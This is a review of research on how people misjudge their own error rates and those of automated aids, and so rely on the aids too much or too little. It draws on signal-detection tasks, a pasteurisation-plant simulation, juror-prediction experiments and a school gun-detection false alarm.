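# Overconfidence and misjudged error rates in people's reliance on automated aids

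## Automated aids, error rates and confidence: the basic concepts

An automated aid is a formula, alarm, detector or AI system that gives a person a judgement that they can accept or reject. Pilots, doctors and soldiers use such aids. Both the aid and the person make mistakes, so to decide which to believe, the person has to estimate the aid's error rate and their own. Research on judgement suggests that people estimate both badly, which may be why they ignore helpful aids and follow misleading ones. There are competing explanations, and comparing them requires a common set of terms.

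In October 2025 a camera system that looks for guns sent out an alert from Kenwood High School in Maryland. It had apparently mistaken a student's bag of crisps for a firearm, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database, an archive of harms involving AI. According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out for review at 7:04 in the evening, and by 7:06 three safety officials had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had received the same alert, reported it to the school's police officer. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, and the student was handcuffed. According to an inspector general's report quoted by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the principal opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the grounds. It is impossible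 to tell whether the principal overrated the system, because missing the cancellation could have led to the same phone call.

Laboratory tasks remove accidents of that kind. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes one in which students looked at about 200 slides of army terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained one soldier in camouflage. After each slide, a "contrast detector" showed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent". The students knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They could take as long as they liked to give their own answer and say how sure they were.

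The short exposure and the camouflage create task uncertainty. The available evidence doesn't settle the right answer, so even a good judge sometimes errs. Other tasks are uncertain because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the aid nor its user can observe. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, gives the example of predicting whether an offender will reoffend.

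Over-reliance means following an aid when one's own judgement would have done better, and under-reliance means ignoring or underweighting an aid that would have improved the result. The older literature calls these "misuse" and "disuse", terms that go back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. "Misuse" in this sense does not imply bad intent. Similarly, where some papers refer to people's "misrepresentation" of error rates, the term means a mistaken mental estimate, not deceit.

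### One aid, several error rates

An error rate is the share of judgements that are wrong, and one can take that share over all cases or within one class of them. Suppose that 5% of cases are targets. The aid raises an alarm on 90% of the targets (its hit rate) and on 10% of the non-targets (its false-alarm rate). In 1,000 cases this gives:

| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
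| All-clear | 5 misses | 855 correct all-clears | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A miss is a target that the aid fails to flag, and a false alarm is an alarm with no target behind it. Down the columns, the aid errs on 10% of targets and 10% of non-targets, and so on 10% of all cases. Along the rows, only 45 of the 140 alarms (about 32%) are right, compared with more than 99% of the all-clears. A user who has heard, correctly, that the aid is "90% accurate" may still badly misjudge how likely an alarm is to be right.

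The reason is the base rate, the share of targets among all cases. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

(hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 50%, as in the soldier slides, 90% of the same aid's alarms would be correct. So if people learn to trust an aid where targets are common and then use it where they are rare, the accuracy they have learned to expect from its alarms will be too high.

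The overall error rate can also mislead. A device that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would err on only 5% of the cases in the table, half the aid's rate. The overall rate is a fair measure only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is what the experimenters told the students in the soldier task. An aid's maker can also make one kind of error rarer and the other more common by raising or lowering the threshold for an alarm. Sensitivity (d′), from signal detection theory, measures how well a judge tells the two states apart regardless of the threshold.

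Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give the base rate too little weight when estimating a probability. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard medical example of breast screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer. As a result, only about 7% of women who test positive once have it. Many people, including physicians, put the figure near 80% because they mistake the hit rate for the chance that a positive result is correct.

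*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a classic experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the proportions were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the two groups should have differed by a factor of 5.44 for every sketch, but the groups gave essentially the same answers. With no sketch, people used the base rate correctly, putting the probability of an engineer at 0.7 or 0.3. When they read a sketch that contained nothing relevant, both groups answered 0.5. Much as with an alarm, vivid evidence about a single case leads people to disregard what they know about cases in general.

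Tversky and Kahneman explain such errors by heuristics, simple rules of thumb that replace a hard calculation. People judge whether someone is an engineer by how much the sketch resembles an engineer (representativeness), judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and estimate quantities by adjusting from a starting value (anchoring). These rules usually work well, but the errors they produce are predictable in direction. People can also use an aid's output as a shortcut. Automation bias, a term that Dzindolet and colleagues take from Mosier and Skitka, means using that output instead of seeking and weighing information. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that, with imperfect aids, automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses what the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, where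 a person acts on the aid's wrong advice.

### Confidence and its measurement

Few people count their own mistakes, so researchers instead ask them how confident they are, usually as a probability of being right. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites a well-known example in which participants chose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then gave a probability between 50% and 100% that their answer was right.

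Calibration is the match between people's stated probabilities and their actual accuracy. A person who says "80%" on ten questions and gets eight right is well calibrated at that level. The overconfidence score is the mean stated probability minus the proportion right, so someone with an average confidence of 0.85 who gets seven out of ten right scores 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15. This score is cruder than calibration because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a person claims certainty on five questions and 60% on five others, and gets four right in each set. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.80, so the overconfidence score is zero, yet the "certain" answers were no more accurate than the hesitant ones, which makes this person's confidence a poor guide to when to hold out against an aid.

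The Brier score penalises both faults. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. The score takes the stated probability of each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares for each case and averages these sums over all cases. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. With only two possible outcomes, the two squares are equal, so later work often counts just one, and the scale runs from 0 to 1.

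On that shorter scale, a person who says "90%" on ten questions and gets seven right scores 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure, for an average of 0.25. The person would have scored the same by saying "50%" every time. Saying "70%", the actual success rate, would have lowered the score to 0.21.

Good calibration alone is not enough for a good score. In Brier's own example, on the longer scale, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who said "30%" on all ten would have been perfectly calibrated but would have had a worse score, 0.42, because those forecasts would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones.

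"Overconfidence" covers more than the score of that name. Moore and Healy separate three forms:

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, like a student who believes that five quiz answers were right when three were.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, like a student who expects the best mark in the class when half the class did better.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the truth, which shows up as ranges that are too narrow. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

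These forms of overconfidence can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but also wrongly believe that they did worse than others. Most studies of overestimation measure confidence question by question, which cannot separate overestimation from overprecision because being too sure of one answer is both. Choosing between oneself and an aid is a kind of placement, in which people compare themselves with a machine instead of with other people. A positive overconfidence score therefore does not by itself show that a person ranks their own judgement above the aid's.

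### A standard for good reliance

A person who must rely on either their own judgment or the aid in every case should choose whichever is more accurate, provided all errors are equally serious. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term "rational baseline" for the better of the two scores that the person and the aid would achieve alone. Someone who can choose case by case can sometimes do better. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but errs on snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers override it.

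Take the soldier task with some invented numbers. Suppose a person gets a clear view on one slide in five and is right on 95% of those slides. The person is right on 60% of the others, which makes 67% overall. The aid is right on 80% of slides, whether or not the view is clear. Always following the aid therefore gives 80%. Trusting one's own eyes on the clear slides and the aid on the rest gives 83% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80). So it is right to override a better aid when one's own evidence in a particular case is strong. But the gain here is only three points, and it depends on knowing which views were clear.

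This standard concerns what a person could expect at the time. Many studies instead call reliance appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out right and rejected advice that turned out wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* calls the two standards "strategy-graded" and "outcome-graded" reliance and argues for the first. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure about a case and has an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the aid is sensible, but under outcome grading it counts as over-reliance if the aid turns out to be wrong. Or suppose a person follows the same advice from an aid on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under outcome grading, only the first decision counts as appropriate, though nobody could have told the two applications apart. The objection is sound, but researchers still use outcome grading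 because it requires only the right answers, whereas strategy grading requires an estimate of how likely the person and the aid each were to be right.

### Four false beliefs

A person can rate their own accuracy too high or too low, and can do the same with the aid's. Each mistake predicts an error of reliance:

| False belief | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| Own accuracy rated too high | Under-reliance |
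| Own accuracy rated too low | Over-reliance |
| Aid's accuracy rated too high | Over-reliance |
| Aid's accuracy rated too low | Under-reliance |

Whether people rely on an aid depends on how they rate its accuracy compared with their own, a comparison Dzindolet and colleagues call the aid's perceived utility. A false belief about either accuracy does no harm unless it changes the choice. The person in the example, who is right on 67% of slides and has an aid that is right on 80%, could believe they were right on 75% and still sensibly defer to the aid. If they believed they were right on 85%, they would rely on themselves instead, unless they overrated the aid by as much and the two errors cancelled out. The same under-reliance can therefore come from overrating oneself or underrating the aid, and behaviour alone does not show which.

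People often start out with a high opinion of machines. Dzindolet and colleagues report that students who knew the contrast detector was imperfect, but had not yet seen it work, expected it to make about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% accuracy) and a human helper to make about 46 (77% accuracy). This expectation of near-perfection is called bias toward automation. It is a belief about the aid, whereas automation bias is a way of using its output, and a person can have either without the other.

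A person may also hold a false belief about only one class of an aid's judgements. Someone who knows that the aid in the first table errs on 10% of cases, but neglects the base rate, will badly underestimate how often its alarms are false. That person will probably over-rely on the alarms in particular.

### How studies score reliance

To see whether advice changed an answer, a researcher must know what the person would have said without it. Most studies therefore have participants answer, see the aid's advice, and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI and found that 20 used such a sequence.

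When a participant's first answer matches the aid's advice, the final answer can't show whether the participant relied on the aid or ignored it. The person in the soldier example would agree with the aid on about 60% of slides without looking at it, if the two err independently. A high rate of agreement may show only that both are fairly good at the task.

Disagreements are informative. von Felten and colleagues use a scheme by Schemmer and co-workers that sorts them into four outcomes:

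| First answer | Advice | Participant keeps first answer | Participant switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Each row yields a score between 0 and 1. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the first row where the participant kept their answer, and relative AI reliance is the share in the second row where the participant switched. A participant who received wrong advice on 20 slides after a correct first answer, and kept that answer on 12, has a relative self-reliance of 0.6. One who switched on 28 of 40 slides in the second row has a relative AI reliance of 0.7. Separate scores matter because a person who always follows the aid scores 1 for relative AI reliance but 0 for relative self-reliance.

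Ten of the 22 studies in the review took this approach. Another ten used an older one that looks only at the advice and the final answer. The older approach counts participants as having "over-relied" if they start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer as advice and stick to it, even if the advice had no influence. The newer approach does not count this case, so rates of over-reliance from the two groups of studies are not comparable.

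A pooled score for appropriate reliance can also rise because people follow a usually correct aid more often, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with and without written explanations, the explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

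Guo and colleagues point out that grading reliance by outcomes produces a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers count errors, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. The soldier example shows how this can happen. Over 1,000 slides, someone following the best policy would give up a right first answer for wrong advice 96 times, and keep a wrong first answer despite right advice only 8 times. Based on these counts, a person who could not have done better would appear to over-rely on the aid.

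Their remedy starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the aid when the two disagree. They compare it with an ideal decision-maker's level on the same cases, and call any excess over-reliance and any shortfall under-reliance. They then split the lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the soldier example, the two parties disagree on 398 slides in 1,000, and the ideal decision-maker follows the aid on 352 of them, or 88%. A person who followed it in 88% of disagreements chosen at random would have no reliance loss, but would be right on about 78.5% of slides, which is worse than following the aid every time.

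## The view that people compare their own error rate with the aid's

People may rely on an aid too much or too little because they compare its accuracy with their own and misjudge one or both. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2001, in the paper that describes the soldier task. Their framework also covers automation bias and people's motivation to make an effort, but the comparison is the part that links reliance to misjudged error rates.

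### How the comparison works

A user's estimate of an aid's reliability partly reflects its actual reliability, but bias toward automation raises the estimate. Before users have any experience with the aid, they can base their estimate only on stereotypes about machines.

Users' estimates of their own reliability partly reflect how reliable they actually are, which depends on the difficulty of the task, but self-serving biases also raise these estimates. The evidence for these biases comes from social psychology, where studies have found that people overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, go into negotiations overconfident, and exaggerate their contribution to group work. These studies did not measure how often people miss a soldier on a slide, so applying their findings to detection tasks is a hypothesis.

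The user then compares the two estimates. If the aid seems the better of the two, its perceived utility is high and the user tends to rely on it. Dzindolet and colleagues present this in words and diagrams, but a simple equation makes the consequences easier to see. Let A be the aid's accuracy and M the person's own, and let a and m be the amounts by which the person overrates each:

perceived utility = (A + a) − (M + m)

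The person should use the aid when A is greater than M, but will use it when perceived utility is above zero. They will therefore reject a better aid only if m − a is larger than A − M. In the earlier example, where the person is right on 67% of slides and the aid on 80%, they would reject the aid only if they overrated themselves by at least 13 points more than they overrated the aid. If they expected the aid to be 93% accurate, as the students in the soldier experiments did on average, they would have to put their own accuracy above 93%. The two biases offset each other, so a strong bias toward automation should make under-reliance rare among people who have not yet seen the aid work.

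Older theories did not compare the machine's reliability with the user's own. Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, linked people's use of a machine to how much they trusted it. Cohen and co-workers later defined trust as the perceived probability that the machine is reliable in a given situation. Dzindolet and colleagues object that such an estimate means little without a standard of comparison, and they use the user's own reliability as that standard.

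On this view, a more reliable aid need not attract more use. This might explain a result from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. The automation was right 87.5% of the time for one group and 56.25% for another, yet both groups relied on it too much. The view predicts this if both groups thought the automation was more reliable than they were. But it could also have explained a difference between the groups, if only one group had thought so. Without a measure of people's beliefs, the result gives the view little support.

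### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

The idea of a comparison developed from experiments in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an early experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose a little while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

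Trust alone did not determine which operators took manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant that also examined operators' confidence in their own manual control. In the second experiment, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so distrust may lead people to watch an aid more closely as well as to switch it off.

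Those percentages probably overstate the support for the comparison. The statistical model also included the operator's past use of automatic control. Dzindolet and colleagues note that some operators favoured manual control and others automatic, and that they rarely switched during a session, even after a fault. A model that includes these habits and biases can therefore fit well even if the comparison adds little.

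Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built this inertia into a formal model. They define an operator's preference for automatic control as trust minus self-confidence, and update it step by step:

new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × (believed capability of the automation − believed capability of manual control) + noise

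The parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight current beliefs receive. An operator in manual control switches to automatic only when the preference rises above a threshold, and switches back only when it falls below the negative of that threshold. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.27 to match data from 24 people.

Suppose an operator rates the automation's capability at 0.9 and their own at 0.6, which gives a preference of 0.3 for automation. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.2, and the operator notices at once. Without noise, the preference falls to −0.05, then −0.225, and then −0.31, so the operator takes over only at the third step. After a repair, they need another five steps to return to automatic control. During both delays, the operator uses the wrong mode despite having correct beliefs about capability. If the automation's capability exceeded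 the operator's by less than 0.27, an operator who began in manual control would never switch unless noise pushed the preference over the threshold.

The model also shows how a false belief can last. Each trial in Gao and Lee's data began in automatic control, so operators always saw how the automation performed, but they could learn how well they performed manually only by taking over. An operator who leaves the automation on because they underrate their own skill gets no evidence that they are wrong.

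The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions of the experiment. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the fit shows that the model can describe how these operators behaved, but not that it could have predicted their behavior.

Muir and Moray concluded from a related experiment on the plant that trust in a machine begins with faith, then comes to depend on its dependability and lastly on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This finding concerns the sources of trust and doesn't settle how people weigh trust against self-confidence. Researchers still commonly assume that people do weigh the two. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*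 (2025), for example, describes both as governing decisions about reliance.

### The Fort Sill experiments

The slides in the soldier task showed terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. In one experiment, half the students learned that they would see the contrast detector's verdict before each of their 200 decisions, and the other half learned that they would see the previous participant's verdict. The students' forecasts averaged 14.19 errors for the detector and 46.17 for the human helper.

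These forecasts are the main evidence for bias toward automation, although some earlier research had found that people begin with low expectations of machines. But students were comparing the machine with another student, whereas perceived utility depends on how people compare the machine with themselves. A student who expected another student to make 46 errors may have expected to make far fewer.

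*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) concerns devices that help soldiers avoid firing on their own side. In its experiment, 91 students viewed 226 slides, either without help or with an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students with an aid saw its verdict before answering.

The researchers calculated that students' error rate was 0.27 on slides where the aid was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right. Each rate is a measure from signal detection theory, 1 minus the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, rather than the proportion of wrong answers. The researchers counted errors made when the aid was wrong as misuse, or over-reliance, and errors made when it was right as disuse, or under-reliance. They concluded that misuse was more common than disuse, whatever the aid's accuracy.

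Other experiments reversed the order, and their results suggested the opposite. Students gave their answer and stated their confidence before seeing the detector's answer. After all 200 slides, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student could then earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, and had to decide whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Of the students told that the detector had made far fewer errors, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and co-workers, 67% of students chose to ignore an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

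The students gave up little money by choosing their own answers. A student who was right on 70% of slides when the aid was right on 85% would have lost 75 cents on average. But it is still hard to explain the choice by a false belief about who was more accurate, because the experimenters had just given the students both error counts. Some students may have doubted the counts. They could hardly have been hoping to improve, since they chose after the last slide and the choice apparently settled whose finished answers would earn the coupons.

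The students' written explanations suggest that they relied on themselves for several reasons. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they did so because they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves, as one would expect if people act on perceived utility. Among students who had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did, 71% wrote that they would not earn more by choosing it. They were right, and relying on oneself in that case is not under-reliance. But this doesn't explain why they chose themselves, since they would not have earned less by choosing the aid either. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control.

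Other students felt obliged to rely on themselves. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do." Reasons of this kind came from 24 students with a human helper (43.64%) but only 9 with an automated aid (16.67%). Perhaps it feels worse to take a reward for another student's work than for a machine's. Students may choose for one reason and then give a more respectable one, so these answers are weak evidence of what caused the choice. Still, a person can think it fairer to earn their own coupons without believing that they are more accurate than the aid.

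Beliefs about error rates do seem to have some influence. In an experiment published in 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students about the detector's superior performance after each slide, at the end of the task, or both. This feedback reduced disuse, as it should if some students had misjudged the two error rates. But in the earlier experiment 81% still chose themselves over the detector, which suggests that accurate information is often not enough.

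Another difficulty for this view comes from three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on themselves (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002). The students rated automated aids above human ones, yet were more likely to disuse the automated aids. If perceived utility alone determined use, they would have used the higher-rated aid more. The researchers' explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect, which makes its visible errors especially damaging. If so, a person's rating of an aid before the task may be a poor predictor of how they will rate it after seeing it fail.

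### Why more errors with a wrong aid do not show over-reliance

The figures of 0.27 and 0.13 don't show that the students relied too much on the aid. A person who ignored the aid would err equally often whether it was right or wrong, provided its errors fell on slides no harder than the rest. Anyone who gives the aid some weight will avoid some errors when it is right and make additional ones when it is wrong, so even a person who uses it perfectly will err more often when it is wrong.

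Signal detection theory gives the size of the effect. Represent the evidence that a person gets from a slide by a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on d′/2 if a soldier is present and on −d′/2 if not. Suppose that half the slides contain a soldier, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that an aid with accuracy r is equally accurate on both kinds of slide and errs independently of the person. The ideal user adds the aid's evidence to their own, giving the aid's verdict a weight of L = ln(r/(1 − r)). Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the user's error rates are:

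error rate when the aid is wrong = Φ(L/d′ − d′/2)

error rate when the aid is right = Φ(−L/d′ − d′/2)

L is positive for any aid that is right more than half the time, so the first rate is always higher than the second. For someone who would be right on 81% of slides alone (a d′ of 1.74), ideal use gives:

| Aid's accuracy | Error rate when aid is wrong | Error rate when aid is right | Right answers overall |
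|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 81% |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.07 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.02 | 92% |

The students' rates of 0.27 and 0.13 almost exactly match those of an ideal user of the worst aid. But many of the students had a better aid, and ideal use of it would have produced a much wider gap between the two rates. If we treat the published rates as simple proportions, the students gave the aid the weight appropriate for one that is about 61% accurate. On this reading, they relied on it too little, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

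This calculation is rough. The published rates are averages over aids of different accuracy, and the 81% unaided accuracy is an estimate derived from those rates using the model, not a measurement. The aid may also have erred more often on the harder slides. If a detector misses soldiers whose camouflage also hides them from people, people will make more errors on those slides even if they ignore the detector. The figures are therefore compatible with too much reliance, too little, or about the right amount.

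The same experiment produced better evidence of poor reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more accurate aids. If students gave the same weight to an aid that was 60% accurate and one that was 90% accurate, they must have relied too much on the first, too little on the second, or both. This also counts against perceived utility as an explanation, because students knew how accurate their aid was, and far more of them should have judged it better than themselves at 90% than at 60%. In defence of that explanation, the students heard the figure only early in the task and may have stopped thinking about it.

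Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, avoided this problem by comparing people's performance with the best possible use of an aid that was right 93% of the time.

### Two hundred decisions against one

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between their experiments to automation bias. Students who see the aid's verdict first can use it as a shortcut, while students who have already answered cannot. But the experiments differed in other ways too. In one, the researchers measured error rates, and students could decide on each of 226 slides whether to accept the aid's verdict, trusting it when they had seen little and overruling it when they had seen the soldier clearly. In the other, students made a single choice between their own answers and the aid's for every trial that might earn a coupon, and the researchers measured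 the share who chose their own.

The same beliefs could have produced both results. A student might think that they are right 81% of the time and the aid 61%. If they combine the two sources sensibly on each slide, their error rates will be close to 0.27 and 0.13. If they must pick one source for every trial, they will pick themselves. The researchers would record over-reliance in the first case and under-reliance in the second, even though automation bias had played no part. These beliefs can't fully explain the choices of the 81% who chose their own answers, because the experimenters had told them that the aid was better, but the contrast alone is not evidence of automation bias.

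An experiment could separate the possible causes by varying the order and the type of decision independently. Some participants would see the aid's verdict before answering, and others would see it afterwards. Half of each group would give a final answer on every slide, and the other half would make one choice for the whole set.

People also under-rely on advice they get during a task. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often neglected the advice from both. So people can neglect advice without facing a single all-or-nothing choice or believing that the advice comes from a machine.

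### Predictions and disputed links

If perceived utility determines reliance, changing people's beliefs about their own accuracy or the aid's should affect reliance most when it changes which of the two they think is more accurate. Feedback that corrects both beliefs should lead most people to choose the more accurate option. If a harder task reduces people's accuracy by more than the aid's, they should turn to the aid if they notice this and under-rely on it more if they don't.

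Other researchers dispute parts of this view. Sieck and Arkes, who studied people's neglect of statistical formulas, attribute this neglect mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, an explanation that doesn't require a false belief about the aid. Others accept that people compare the two error rates, but think people mainly misjudge the aid, especially after seeing it make an error.

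Researchers also disagree about whether people act on the comparison at all. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three reasons someone might make the wrong choice. They may not realise that they have a choice (a recognition error), they may misjudge the value of an option (an appraisal error), or they may knowingly choose the worse one (an action error). Perceived utility explains only appraisal errors. The students who thought it fairer to earn their own coupons may have made action errors, and correcting their beliefs about accuracy would not have changed their choice.

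Another possibility is that people weigh their own evidence and the aid's verdict in each case instead of comparing overall error rates. Someone who gave too much weight to either their own evidence or the verdict could know both error rates exactly and still rely on the aid too little or too much.

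## The view that overconfidence in one's own judgement causes neglect of aids

People may neglect a good aid because they think their own judgement is better than it is, even if they judge the aid correctly. In the equation for perceived utility, m is the amount by which people overrate themselves. If this error causes the neglect, lowering m should make people use the aid more.

### Baseball fans and financial analysts

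Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe two earlier studies that link confidence to neglect of decision aids. In the first, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a quiz on the rules of baseball, then asked them to pick which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing. The researchers also told them that a simple rule, always choosing the player whose team finished highest, would be right about 75% of the time.

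People who did well on the quiz used the rule less than people who did badly and picked fewer winners, but were more confident in their picks. Their extra knowledge can't have justified ignoring the rule, since they would have done better by following it. But overconfidence may not be why they ignored it, because they also differed from the others in other ways, and a keen fan, for example, may enjoy working out the answer.

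In the second study, Whitecotton (1996) had professional financial analysts forecast company earnings with an aid. The analysts rated their confidence after a couple of practice trials, before the main task, and the more confident ones relied on the aid less. Because the ratings came first, relying less on the aid can't have caused the confidence. However, the confident analysts may have been better forecasters, in which case they had good reason to rely on the aid less.

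Neglect is also common in practice. Corey and Merenstein developed a formula for diagnosing acute heart disease and tested it in an emergency room where doctors had to use it. Once doctors could choose whether to use it, they applied it to only 2.8% of patients. Overconfidence could explain this, but so could the effort of applying the formula. Doctors may also feel that a formula's overall record is weak evidence of whether it is right about the patient in front of them.

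### A formula for predicting jurors' opinions

Sieck and Arkes wanted to test whether changing people's confidence would change how much they used an aid. They would reject the overconfidence view if a treatment reduced overconfidence but didn't increase use of the aid.

Participants played a new lawyer who had to predict whether prospective jurors would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life. The jurors were real people who had answered a US opinion survey in 1993. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking habits, attendance at religious services and opinion of sex before marriage. They predicted "yes" or "no" and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right.

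The aid was a statistical equation that combined the same five facts. It correctly predicted the answers of 77% of the 286 jurors whose data Sieck and Arkes used to build it, and of 74% of 184 new jurors. Predicting "yes" every time would have been right for 60% of the new jurors, and predicting from the best single fact, the juror's opinion of premarital sex, would have been right for 70%. Participants learned that the equation had been right 77% of the time and might do slightly worse on new jurors. They had to click a button to see its prediction and the probability it gave of being right.

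In each experiment, participants judged a first block of jurors and then a final block, from which the main results come. The treatments all took place during or just after the first block:

| Experiment | Treatment | Jurors for whom participants viewed the equation | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer after each juror | 43% → 30% | 77% → 76% | 65% → 65% |
| 2 | Prompts to monitor disagreements with the equation | 29% → 39% | 74% → 75% | 67% → 67% |
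| 2 | Graphs of confidence and accuracy | 29% → 26% | 74% → 73% | 67% → 67% |
| 3 | Graphs, then questions about them from memory | 48% → 68% | 74% → 74% | 64% → 68% |

The arrows run from participants without the treatment to those with it. For the second experiment, they run from people who received neither treatment to people who received one.

The first experiment had 114 students, about half of whom had no access to the equation. Those without it judged 61% or 62% of the jurors correctly, but their mean confidence was 75% or 76%. Access to the equation raised accuracy to 65%, well below the equation's own accuracy. Telling students the correct answer after each of 120 jurors did not reduce their overconfidence, so this experiment could not test whether overconfidence causes people to neglect aids.

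Laziness is an unlikely reason for the neglect, because copying the equation's answer takes less work than judging a juror. Sieck and Arkes paid each of the 148 participants in their second experiment $10, but those in the condition repeated from the first experiment viewed the equation for 29% of jurors, compared with 30% in the unpaid group. Arkes and his co-workers had earlier found that stronger motivation made people use a formula less.

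The two treatments in the second experiment also failed to reduce overconfidence. One was a question, repeated every 40 jurors, about whether participants had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. The other was graphs comparing their confidence with their accuracy, including a separate graph for disagreements. The question led people to view the equation more often in the final block, but their confidence was no lower, even at the end of the first block, so something other than reduced confidence probably caused the change. Sieck and Arkes suggest that the question made people look at the equation often and so become used to it.

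### Right 24% of the time, but expecting 61%

At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often they and the equation had each been right when the two disagreed. They were told that one or the other must have been right each time, and the computer made the two percentages add up to 100. Participants who had received no feedback estimated on average that they had been right 61% of the time, which was 37 points above the actual figure of about 24%.

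Participants with access to the equation gave the same answer as it did for about 80% of jurors. For a typical participant without feedback, the final block of 60 jurors therefore looked roughly like this:

| | Jurors | Participant right | Equation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Different answers | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 39 (65%) | 45 (75%) |

The participant lost six correct answers by going against the equation on 12 jurors, yet believed they had been right about seven of the 12.

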